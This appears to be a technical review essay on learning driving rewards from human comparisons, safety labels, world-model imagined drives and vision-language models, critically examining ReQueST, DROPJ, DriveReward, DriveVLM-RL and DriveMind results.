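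They also tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the start of training. A program made these comparisons using the true reward, and they averaged the results over five runs per robot task and three per Atari game. The policies trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, which is probably why the early clips taught the network about losing points but not about winning them.

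This is the closest test of Hilleli and El-Yaniv's decision to label only once, and it suggests they took a risk. The risk was smaller than in Pong because their starting policy could already drive and wandered through all four lanes. But they could have reduced it without extra labelling by having the instructor label for 15 minutes before practice and then for five minutes on nine occasions during the four days. If the car had settled on the hard shoulder, the next five minutes of labelling would have produced about 2,500 labelled images from there. The shoulder would then have appeared in the labelled images roughly as often as the car visited it, which would have kept the frequency ratio from the earlier error bound small.

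When the reward changes during practice, the policy has to relearn whatever depended on the old scores. Christiano and colleagues chose their learning algorithms partly for their robustness to such changes. The steering program would also have had to recalculate the rewards stored in its memory, although with only 5,000 frames this would have taken little time.

Labelling during practice also leaves gaps. Once the policy drives well, most new clips show good driving, which McKinney and colleagues suspected was a problem in their retraining tests. The car still has to make each mistake before anyone can label it.

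### How a network learns from comparisons

A comparison does not give a reward for any single state, so the network has to infer one. For two clips, let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the rewards the network gives to their states. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(S₁)/(exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, P is 0.73. Training minimises

L = −[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

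where μ is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and 0.5 if they thought the two were equally good. Only the difference between the sums matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing when the clips are equally long.

People sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which replaces the predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. This caps the loss from any one answer at about 3, so a single mistake cannot distort the network much.

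They preferred comparisons to numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently, especially in the robot tasks. Even when a program gave the feedback, the networks in those tasks learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, where they kept little more than the sign of each reward, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's lane labels also have only two values, so comparisons might add little there. Comparisons should help more with questions of degree, such as which of two cars gave a cyclist more room.

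The network learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame, and it would have needed many more comparisons with single frames. People took three to five seconds to make each comparison.

Christiano and colleagues trained a car in the Atari racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although the game's own score does not reward keeping level. Training took about 1,300 comparisons. The car learned to stay almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it, so labelling during practice had not made it robust to a new scene.

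### Choosing what to ask

Most moments of a drive are uninformative because the network already scores them correctly. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward networks and chose questions by *ensemble disagreement*. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed the person the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

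ReQueST, Reddy and colleagues' method from the earlier comparison of label counts, does not wait for the car to produce an interesting clip. It first trains a world model on recordings without rewards. An optimiser then searches for an imaginary drive that maximises

J(drive) + λ log p(drive)

J measures how useful it should be to ask the instructor about the drive, p is the world model's estimate of how likely the drive is, and λ sets the importance of realism. The method uses four versions of J in turn.

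| The drive maximises | Purpose | Typical result in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | Get answers likely to change the network | Drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Find false positives | Drives along the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Find unsafe states that normal driving rarely reaches | Leaves the road as fast as possible |
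| Novelty | Cover states unlike the labelled ones | Stands still |

The user labels each step as "good", "neutral" or "unsafe". The reward network outputs a probability for each class, and the reward is their weighted sum:

reward = p(good) × R_good + p(neutral) × R_neutral + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe

Reddy and colleagues chose the three constants by hand. In Car Racing they used 10 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe, because they did not want the car to be too cautious. If the network gives a step a 10 per cent chance of being good and a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe, the reward is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, slightly better than a neutral step. In their navigation task, with constants of 1, 0 and −10, the same probabilities give −8.9. The programmer therefore still decides how heavily to penalise the states that the user considers unsafe.

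To measure uncertainty, they trained four networks on the same labels from different random starting points. The disagreement is the average, over the networks, of

Σ p_i(c) log(p_i(c)/p̄(c))

where p_i(c) is network i's probability for class c, p̄(c) is the ensemble's average, and the sum runs over the three classes. With only two networks, if one gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and "good" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse, the disagreement is 0.37. If both give each class 0.5, it is zero. The networks are then unsure but agree about it, perhaps because the car really is on the line.

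The disagreement is also zero if the networks all confidently make the same mistake, such as associating the guard rail with "good". Drives that maximise predicted reward help reveal such mistakes, because they show the user what the ensemble rates highly even when its members agree.

### Which result belongs to which game?

ReQueST's most impressive result comes from a simple navigation task, not from driving. A point moves around a square with a goal and a trap. It starts in the corner far from the trap during training, and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during the test. The baseline methods could only get feedback on positions they reached during training, so they did not learn to detect any unsafe states. In the test, their policies ended up in the trap 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward network detected all the unsafe states, and its policy never entered the trap.

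The task made it fairly easy for the instructor to judge dangerous states before the car reached them. ReQueST could query any position on the map in a single step, and the researchers had written the movement rule by hand, so the method did not depend on a learned world model that might be wrong. They also deliberately chose a large change in starting position for the test. When the test used the original starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the baselines.

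Reddy and colleagues' Car Racing experiments used a learned world model, but they did not change the distribution of starting states, and a program took the user's place. ReQueST still did better than its baselines, mainly because the baselines' drives seldom left the road and so produced few unsafe examples. Removing the drives with low predicted reward hurt performance most.

The best setting for λ also differed between the two tasks. In the navigation task, ReQueST had to be able to show the instructor unrealistic jumps, whereas in Car Racing it worked best when every drive followed the world model's predictions. An image that no real drive could produce is hard to judge and unlikely to matter later. The optimiser initially produced incomprehensible Car Racing drives, so Reddy and colleagues made each one start from a real recorded image.

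*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The program had a first-person view and controlled a figure that collected apples on a platform, where falling off the edge counted as unsafe. Twenty contractors each explored for eight hours to record data for the world model. A contractor then watched clips generated by that model and drew a curve for each to show how the reward should rise and fall, which took ten hours in total.

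A standard reinforcement learning program fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the platform, and the only unsafe events during its training were the contractors' own falls. ReQueST collected about two of the three apples, while the standard program collected all three.

The type of feedback made a large difference. With the labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe" instead of curves, the figure barely managed to collect one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 imagined clips showed it eating one, so the network had few "good" examples. A curve that rises as the figure approaches an apple is informative in many more clips. The program also added a hand-written bonus for eating, so the people did not supply the whole reward. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand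 and Saisubramanian (2024) choose both the state to ask about and the type of feedback to request.

### Driving inside the world model

Searching for informative drives takes a lot of computing. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' tests, ReQueST needed 3 minutes and 14 seconds to create each 50-step clip, so the 75 clips for its best model required about four hours of waiting.

In their own method, DROPJ, a person creates the drives by steering with the arrow keys while the world model generates the images. The person sometimes leaves the road deliberately. In Car Racing, ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. The person then watches pairs of short clips from these drives and labels each clip as safe or unsafe. The person chooses the better clip, or calls them equal, only if both are safe.

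The safety answers, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call *justifications*, change the target μ in the comparison formula. They introduced the idea in *How to train your agent* (2022), where people gave justifications while the policy was learning. In DROPJ, μ is 1 for a safe clip over an unsafe one, 0.75 for the preferred of two safe clips, and 0.5 if the two are equally good or both unsafe.

Suppose the network's reward sums are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, so P is 0.73. Training pushes the two sums apart with strength μ − P. If the second clip showed the car on the grass, the target μ is 1 and the push is 0.27. If both clips were safe and the person preferred the first, μ is 0.75 and the push is 0.02. In the second case, the push reaches zero once the sums differ by log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. When μ is 1, no finite difference brings the push to zero, so the gap keeps growing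 until training stops.

The table shows the effort behind the best Car Racing model of each type.

| Feedback | Questions | Seconds per question | Minutes answering | Time to create the drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on ReQueST's drives | 3,675 | 1.66 | 102 | 242 minutes of computing |
| Labels on a person's drives | 2,205 | 1.66 | 61 | 5 minutes of driving |
| Comparisons without ties | 500 | 7.09 | 59 | 5 minutes of driving |
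| Comparisons with ties | 500 | 7.36 | 62 | 5 minutes of driving |
| Comparisons with safety answers | 500 | 7.88 | 66 | 5 minutes of driving |

These times leave out the world model, which all five methods share. It needed 600 recorded drives and about ten hours of training on one graphics processor. For a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, it needed 800 drives and 42 hours.

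Beyond the first 20 minutes of answering, comparisons led to much higher returns than labels for the same answering time. The safety answers made the driving safer but reduced the return somewhat. DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than the cars trained on comparisons without ties (p = 0.004) or with ties (p = 0.02). It slowed down for bends that the others took too fast. But its return was significantly lower than that of the car trained on comparisons with ties (p = 0.006).

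A reinforcement learning program that practised in the real game with its true reward reached an average return of about 2,800, after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. DROPJ's car did no learning in the real game. With a second person's answers, it reached an average return of 2,086 and stayed off the grass in all ten test drives.

Kazantzidis and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They describe one original labeller and this second person, who repeated the full set of questions only for DROPJ. So the comparison between kinds of feedback is based on one person's answers, and the p-values reflect variation between test drives, not between people.

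The second person's answers provide some evidence that the safety answers are reproducible. Where both people answered, they disagreed on only 6 of 293 pairs with at least one unsafe clip, compared with 22 of 97 pairs in which both clips were safe. This fits DROPJ's design, which gives more weight to the answers people agree on. That weighting also makes errors in those answers more harmful, and the car's driving collapsed once more than 15 per cent of them were wrong. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using an ensemble to flag answers that differ sharply from its predictions, which caught obvious slips in a preliminary test.

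### Do safety answers put safety first?

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof compares how strongly different pairs push the network during training. When the network scores both drives in a pair equally, P is 0.5, so a safety pair with a target of 1 pushes with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary preference with a target of 0.75 pushes with 0.25. These figures are correct, but they don't prove the theorem. Once P reaches 0.9 for the safety pair, its push falls to 0.1, which is weaker than the push from an ordinary pair still at 0.5. A stronger push during training also doesn't determine which drive has the higher total reward afterwards.

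The claim can fail even when safety has the higher weight, as the theorem requires. Suppose safety pairs have a target of 0.95 and ordinary preferences 0.75, and each labelled pair differs either in safety or by one notch of speed, but never both. A network that fits these targets exactly with a simple sum assigns 1.10 to each notch of speed and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to staying off the grass. It therefore scores a clip that crosses the grass above a safe one if the unsafe clip is three notches faster, since 3 × 1.10 = 3.30. A direct comparison between a fast unsafe clip and a slow safe one would correct this, but only if the person's drives include such a pair. A safety target of 1 makes the failure less likely, but the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips then depends on when training stops.

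Another weakness is that the instructor must treat two unsafe clips as equally bad, even if one shows the car brushing the kerb and the other shows it driving deep into the grass. The network therefore gets no direct information about degrees of danger, which matter most when the car can no longer avoid every hazard.

The experiments support the claim in simple cases. In Car Racing, a higher safety weight generally reduced the time on the grass. With potholes added, lowering the weight of ordinary preferences from 1 to 0.75, which gives safety more relative weight, made the car avoid both grass and potholes more often. In the hardest test, which had both potholes and other cars, the same change reduced collisions with cars but increased the time on the grass and the number of potholes hit.

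Kazantzidis and colleagues have a plausible explanation. People had preferred clips in which the car kept its distance from obstacles, even when neither clip contained a collision, so reducing the weight of these ordinary preferences discarded some safety information. Dangers can also affect one another. When the researchers reduced the weight on avoiding other cars, the car hit slightly more potholes because collisions pushed it into them.

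A designer can make safety a separate constraint instead of adjusting weights. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) do this in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* by combining preferences with safety feedback, and report better results than existing methods on simulated control tasks. Their method learns a policy directly, without separate reward and cost models, so there is no reward network to inspect or reuse.

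Reasons may still help a reward generalise, even if they do not guarantee safety. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) attaches explanations such as "avoids collisions" to preferences. This made the reward up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines under distribution shift, and policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. From an explanation, the network can learn that the collision mattered rather than, for example, the colour of the road.

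### When the world model is wrong

An instructor who judges imaginary drives can only judge what the world model predicts. Suppose the model was trained on recordings with no collisions with a barrier, so it predicts that the car will pass straight through one and continue along the road. The instructor sees a car on the road and labels the clip "good". During a real drive, a planner using the same world model would also predict a clear road beyond the barrier and could steer the car into the barrier. The error would come from the world model's prediction, since the reward network scored the imagined images correctly.

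Checking the reward ensemble would not reveal this, because all its members are given the same imagined road. One could train several world models and look for disagreement between their predictions, but they could all make the same mistake if none of the training recordings contained a collision.

A world model can have a low average error and still mispredict dangerous events. Kazantzidis and colleagues' 600 recorded drives have 1,000 steps each, or 600,000 in total. If a dangerous event fills 60 of those steps, the model could get all 60 wrong and still be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

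For this reason, they included unsafe driving in the recordings. They suggest that real recordings could contain past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle gently stopping against a foam barrier. The car being trained then doesn't have to crash to learn, but only because another car or driver has already supplied the examples.

The evidence on how accurate a world model must be is mixed but fairly encouraging. Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recorded drives from 600 to 25 and repeated the imaginary driving and the labelling. The new world model could barely draw bends, yet DROPJ's car drove only slightly worse. With ten recordings, the car could hardly drive at all. However, the test used ordinary bends in a simple game, and the harder version with obstacles normally needed more recordings.

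To test whether dangerous examples were necessary, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor fell, trained a new world model on the rest and collected new feedback. The resulting policy was about as safe as before. People could still see the figure approaching the edge and give those moments a low reward, so the world model didn't need to show a fall.

The instructor can judge a dangerous state before the car reaches it if the danger is visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the situation changes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Black ice is similar, because the road can look normal until the car slides.

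Labels are also likely to be missing where the world model is least accurate. Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip pairs that were ambiguous or contained *hallucinations*, images distorted by the world model's errors. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs. Skipping is better than guessing, but if the world model distorts rare states most often, the reward network gets the fewest labels for those states. Bakshi and Bose traced their planner's failure in the drawer task to pairs that a person had left undecided.

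## Do language instructions and large pretrained models carry the reward to new roads?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained their reward network on two hours of recorded driving and one hour of labels. Newer systems build the reward on models pretrained on huge collections of images and text, which presumably include many kinds of roads. The best evidence that this helps comes from a reward model that learned from recordings of real traffic and then improved a driving policy in a simulator. The evidence for other systems is weaker, often because researchers tested the trained policy, not the reward, on new roads.

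### Why words might reach further

Many of these systems use CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. Training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together in direction. A programmer can therefore write a sentence such as "the road is clear" and use the cosine similarity between its list and the current image's list as the reward. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

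A guard rail might mislead a reward network trained on a single road. This is less likely with CLIP and a sentence about lanes, because the sentence does not mention the guard rail and CLIP has learned what lanes look like from pictures of many roads. Changing the task also takes only a new sentence instead of another hour of labelling.

The drawback is that the reward no longer uses the instructor's judgement. The people who wrote the captions were describing pictures, not assessing driving, and an instruction like "drive safely" leaves most of the assessment unspecified. One could keep her judgement by training a reward network on her labels, starting from pretrained features. Hilleli and El-Yaniv did a small version of this by starting their reward network from the imitation network's weights.

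It also matters whether the reward or the policy has to generalise. A reward generalises if it scores states on a new road correctly, and a policy does if it drives well there without more training. A car trained in a town without roundabouts may fail at its first one even if its reward would score roundabouts perfectly, because the car doesn't use the reward after training.

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) compared learned rewards with directly trained policies in *From Language to Goals*. Their method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), uses demonstrations to train a network that takes a command and an image and outputs a reward. They report that these rewards transferred to new tasks and environments, whereas policies trained directly to follow commands did poorly. The tests were in simulated houses, where the program had to go to places or move objects, so they involved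 no traffic and little danger. The comparison also favours the reward in one respect, because a program has to practise with a reward before it can act, and it can do so in the new house.

### A driving coach reduced to numbers

In *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2022), a person coaches a car in the CARLA simulator by talking to it. To find out what coaches say, the researchers asked six people to comment freely on driving videos. Most comments were commands ("take a right") or verdicts ("that's not good").

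During training, software transcribes each remark and a classifier assigns it to a category, with 94.4 per cent accuracy. A command replaces the car's own action. For example, "to the left" sets the steering to −0.2. A verdict is converted to a score of 30 for "great", 10 for "good", −10 for "bad" or −30 for "terrible". The program then adjusts the weights in a hand-written reward to bring the reward closer to that score. The reward combines the car's speed, its distance from the centre of the road and its direction.

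This process discards almost all of the language. "You blew another red light" and "You're on the sidewalk" both become −30. The reward has no term for traffic lights, so the first remark can only change how much the program rewards speed, position and direction. The coaches also gave reasons, such as "There's a stop sign so we have to stop", but Wang and colleagues don't list any way to use reasons in training.

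The coaching helped the car learn. It followed its lane in all 100 test episodes, compared with 60 for the same algorithm without a coach. With other vehicles and pedestrians present, it avoided a crash in 73 episodes, compared with 57. However, the researchers did not test commands and verdicts separately, and they attribute much of the gain to people showing the car how to take a turn it had never managed through random exploration. All the tests were in one simulated town, Town 2, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to new roads.

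### From recorded traffic to a simulator

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model with about a billion parameters as its reward model. The model receives an image from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, a route instruction such as "turn left" and a path the car might take. It writes a short assessment of the path and then gives it seven scores. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's network evaluated only the current state, not a planned path.

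The training examples come from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded real-world driving. Because recorded drivers seldom crash, Chen and colleagues added other paths to each scene, taken from a library of movements and from automatic planners. Many of these added paths were bad. They don't describe any human ratings of the paths.

| Score | Where the label came from | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
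| Collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort | Formulas applied to recorded positions | The formulas |
| Following the route | A formula that checks whether the path ends close enough, sideways, to where the recorded driver went | The driver's route |
| Legality | Qwen3.5, a larger vision-language model: 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line, otherwise 1 | The instructions to the model |

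For reinforcement learning, a formula combines the first five scores into one reward:

reward = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12

A path that scores 0.8 for progress and full marks on everything else earns a reward of 11/12, or 0.92. If the path ends in a collision, the reward is 0, so one wrong collision score can switch the reward between 0.92 and 0.

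On 5,000 test samples from the same source as the training data, the model judged collisions correctly in 80.6 per cent of cases and staying on the road in 81.2 per cent. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get both judgements right in only about 65 per cent of cases. The six general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested without this training did worse. The best scored 64.2 per cent on collisions, and two small ones scored only about 30 per cent. So general pretraining was not enough to judge driving, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

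The legality score of 97.6 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. If Qwen3.5 labelled the test samples, as it did the training samples, the score measures agreement with Qwen3.5 rather than with traffic law. Few of the training paths were illegal, so a model that always answered "legal" might also score well.

The test on new roads used Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on CARLA. Chen and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate driving from Bench2Drive, then improved it with reinforcement learning, using different rewards. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

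| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the formulas | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Same formulas, plus learned route and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward improved the driving score about three quarters as much as the exact formulas did, even though its labels all came from real traffic and Bench2Drive simulates different roads. This is good evidence that the reward generalises to new scenes. It is also a retraining test of the kind described earlier, because the benchmark, not the reward model, scored the result. But the policy was trained and tested in the same simulator, so the experiment does not show that it would drive well elsewhere.

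Chen and colleagues attribute the result to strong generalisation without further training, but they do not report how often the model's scores were right on Bench2Drive images. The model could have made many more mistakes there than on nuPlan and still have been useful, as long as it gave better driving a higher reward on average. They also report only one run for each reward, so the two-point gain in the last row may be due to chance.

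Comfort fell sharply with every reward, most of all in the last row. This is probably a fault in the formula, because comfort accounts for at most a sixth of the reward, and an eighth once the route and legality scores are included. A model that reproduced the formula perfectly would have the same fault on every new road.

### Choosing between four good paths

Chen and colleagues also used the reward model during driving, to choose the best of four paths proposed by an existing planner. They tested this on NAVSIM, the nuPlan-based benchmark from which they had drawn the training scenes, so the model did not face a new kind of scene. The planner scored 90.3 without selection and 90.5 when the reward model chose the path. A perfect choice would have scored 93.0, so the reward model achieved about 7 per cent of the possible gain.

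The separate scores show what went wrong. The paths the model chose made more progress (87.1 compared with 84.4) but did slightly worse on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision.

The task was easier on Bench2Drive, which may explain the good result there. A policy that completes only 14.5 per cent of its routes makes large mistakes, which even a rough judge can penalise. Four paths from a good planner are probably much alike, so choosing between them takes the kind of fine distinction that Bakshi and Bose's reward models failed to make. A pretrained reward may therefore bring a poor driver up to a moderate standard on a new road, but not much further.

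In two further experiments, training without the written assessments lowered accuracy on collisions from 80.6 to 71.3 per cent, while omitting the extra pretraining on about 800,000 questions and answers about driving lowered it by less than 0.1 points. Learning to explain a score apparently mattered more than general knowledge of driving, but Chen and colleagues measured this only on nuPlan scenes, where general knowledge should matter least.

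### A reward that calls for help when it detects a cyclist

Large vision-language models are too slow to evaluate every moment of a long training run. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one only when a smaller program detects a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal.

At every step, CLIP compares a top-down view of the road with two fixed sentences, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". The result is

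static reward = 0.5 × similarity to the clear road − 0.5 × similarity to the collision

When the detector finds one of the listed objects, the larger model, Qwen3-VL, generates a description of the danger from the latest camera images, for example "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then compares the camera image with this description and with the clear-road sentence to compute a second reward in the same way. If the detector finds nothing, the second reward is zero.

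To set a target speed, the program adds the two rewards, rescales the sum from a range of −0.1 to 0.2 to a range of 0 to 1, and multiplies the result by the maximum speed. A sum of 0.05 gives a target of half the maximum. A car driving at 80 per cent of the maximum would then be 30 percentage points above the target and get a speed score of 0.7. The program multiplies that score by three others, for keeping to the centre of the lane, pointing along the road and not swaying. A collision also brings a large penalty.

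Nobody labelled any driving for this reward. Its standard for judging driving comes from the researchers' sentences and formulas, a list of ten typical dangers they gave Qwen3-VL as a guide, and whatever CLIP and Qwen3-VL learned from their training data.

Huang and colleagues trained policies with this and other rewards in CARLA's Town 2, then tested them on ten new routes there and in four other towns. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

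| Reward used in training | Success in Town 2 | Success in four other towns | Speed at collision in other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene (hand-written, favours smooth driving) | 40% | 14.3% | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL (CLIP with fixed sentences) | 40% | 6.8% | 11.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 5.8% | 4.9 km/h |

Assuming ten routes per town, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 7 of 120 drives outside Town 2, compared with 17 for the hand-written reward. The ChatScene policy also used a different learning algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. However, DriveVLM-RL's policy collided at lower speed than the others in all four towns, which suggests that it had learned to brake for danger and still did so on unfamiliar roads.

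These figures are weak evidence about whether the reward generalises, because the system discards CLIP, Qwen3-VL and the detector after training, and only the policy drove in the new towns. To test the reward, one would train a new policy in each town with the same sentences and settings. Huang and colleagues did not train CLIP or Qwen3-VL on Town 2, so in a sense the town was already new to the reward's pretrained parts. The 57 per cent success rate there is some evidence that these models carry over to a simulator, although the researchers chose the rescaling limits by experiment.

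Huang and colleagues also applied the reward to one recording from a real car that steered round an obstacle. The reward was positive while the road was clear, turned negative as the car approached the obstacle and recovered afterwards. They take this as a sign that the reward generalises beyond the simulator. One recording cannot show how often the reward would miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the reward did not influence the car. It is also unclear why the larger model was used, since the published list of triggers has no entry for a static obstacle. Either the obstacle matched a listed trigger, or the researchers used a different rule for this recording.

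### Standing still satisfies the sentence

In Huang and colleagues' comparisons, four rewards based on vision and language had a success rate of zero in Town 2, and their cars moved at less than 0.4 km/h on average. Three were designed for robots and one, LORD, for driving. LORD penalises similarity to a description of danger, so it gives a good reward to a parked car, which looks nothing like a collision.

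Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, found the same with these four rewards in their own tests. Adding a speed bonus to LORD raised its success rate from 0 to 67 per cent. The language part was apparently usable, but it gave the car no incentive to move.

A reward can extend to new roads and still miss a new kind of road user that its sentences leave out, as VLM-RL's did in another experiment by Huang and colleagues. They removed all collision penalties and let the drive continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The car trained with VLM-RL, whose fixed sentences concern car accidents, had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles. But it hit an average of 608 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists during training, compared with 556 for the car trained with ChatScene's reward and 476 for the car trained with DriveVLM-RL, whose reward could describe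 such dangers. DriveVLM-RL's advantage is uncertain because its figure varied a lot between runs (its standard deviation was 176).

When the larger model, Qwen3-VL, assessed every moment instead of only those the detector selected, success fell from 57 to 30 per cent in a single training run. Huang and colleagues say that the model described imaginary dangers on clear roads, such as a vehicle that might suddenly appear. They add that the extra work delayed the rewards, so the false alarms may not explain the whole drop.

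### 10,000 real images

DriveMind also uses CLIP to compare a top-down view with two sentences, one describing the present danger and one describing what should happen. When the current image differs enough from stored earlier images, a small vision-language model writes a new pair, for example "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash" and "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance". The small model learned to do this from a larger OpenAI model's answers, so the judgement again comes from models and the researchers who instructed them.

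The full reward adds this comparison to a product of scores for speed, lane position, direction and stability, plus a small term for the predicted next image. Under this formula, breaking a rule reduces the product to zero, but the other terms can still be positive. This contradicts Wasif and colleagues' description of the product as a strict veto that blocks any positive reward when the car breaks one of its rules.

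In Town 2, the trained car reached its destination without a collision in 97 per cent of drives. It did so in 67 per cent without the main language term, and in none without the product of driving scores. The language therefore helped, but the car could not have learned to drive from it alone. Relying on the product also limits how much pretraining can help on a new road, because the product is calculated from measurements such as the distance from the centre of the lane. A simulator provides these everywhere, but a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

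Wasif and colleagues describe tests in four other towns, but they report driving results only for Town 2. Their evidence on new scenes comes from 10,000 dashcam images. They converted each image into a simplified top-down map of the road and vehicles, calculated the language reward and compared the results with those from Town 2.

| | Town 2 | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Average language reward | 0.130 | 0.118 |
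| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Share of images with a positive reward | 88.0% | 77.4% |
| Share with a negative reward | 12.0% | 22.6% |

They conclude that the reward transfers effectively to real driving because the two distributions are similar, but this does not follow. If the reward were right for all 10,000 images and someone shuffled the scores at random among them, the average, the spread and the share of positive rewards would stay the same, but a clear road might now have the score of a near-collision. Comparing distributions cannot detect this, because it ignores which image received which score.

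One should not expect even a correct reward to have similar distributions on simulated and real images. If the real images showed twice as many dangerous situations as the simulation, a correct reward would be negative about twice as often. The share of negative rewards did almost double, which could mean that the real streets were more dangerous or that the reward was wrong more often. Only a person judging individual images could determine which.

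The similarity is not very close either. Wasif and colleagues measure a Wasserstein distance of 0.028, about a third of the standard deviation in Town 2. This distance is the average amount the scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The conversion to top-down maps also removed much of the visual difference between real and simulated streets, such as lighting and weather, so the test mostly covered new road layouts. It also depended on another network to draw the maps correctly.

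### Where human judgement remains

Some driving rewards use people's or models' preferences between drives. Chen and colleagues discuss one, Gen-Drive, whose reward model learns from pairs of drives in which one is preferred. They argue that preferences alone are not enough because driving, unlike conversation, has explicit standards such as avoiding collisions. That is a fair reason to include those standards, but the loss of comfort in their own experiment shows that explicit standards can leave out something a passenger comparing two drives would notice at once.

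In Revolve, a language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and human feedback on the resulting driving guides the search for better ones. The finished reward uses measurements from the simulator, so a change in the road's appearance should not affect it. A variant, Revolve-Auto, replaces the human feedback with automatic feedback.

Wasif and colleagues trained cars with these rewards in Town 2, as did Huang and colleagues. In Wasif and colleagues' tests, cars trained with the human-feedback version succeeded in 83 per cent of drives, and those trained with the automatic version in 63 per cent. Huang and colleagues' tests added pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and cars trained with either version succeeded in 40 per cent of drives.

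VLM-RL fell even further between the two sets of tests, from 93 to 40 per cent. The test conditions differed, so we cannot safely conclude that none of these rewards could handle the new road users. One hand-written reward, from Chen, Li and Tomizuka, rose from 8 to 50 per cent, although the added traffic should have made the task harder. The two groups' routes or training settings must therefore also have affected the results, perhaps as much as the rewards did.
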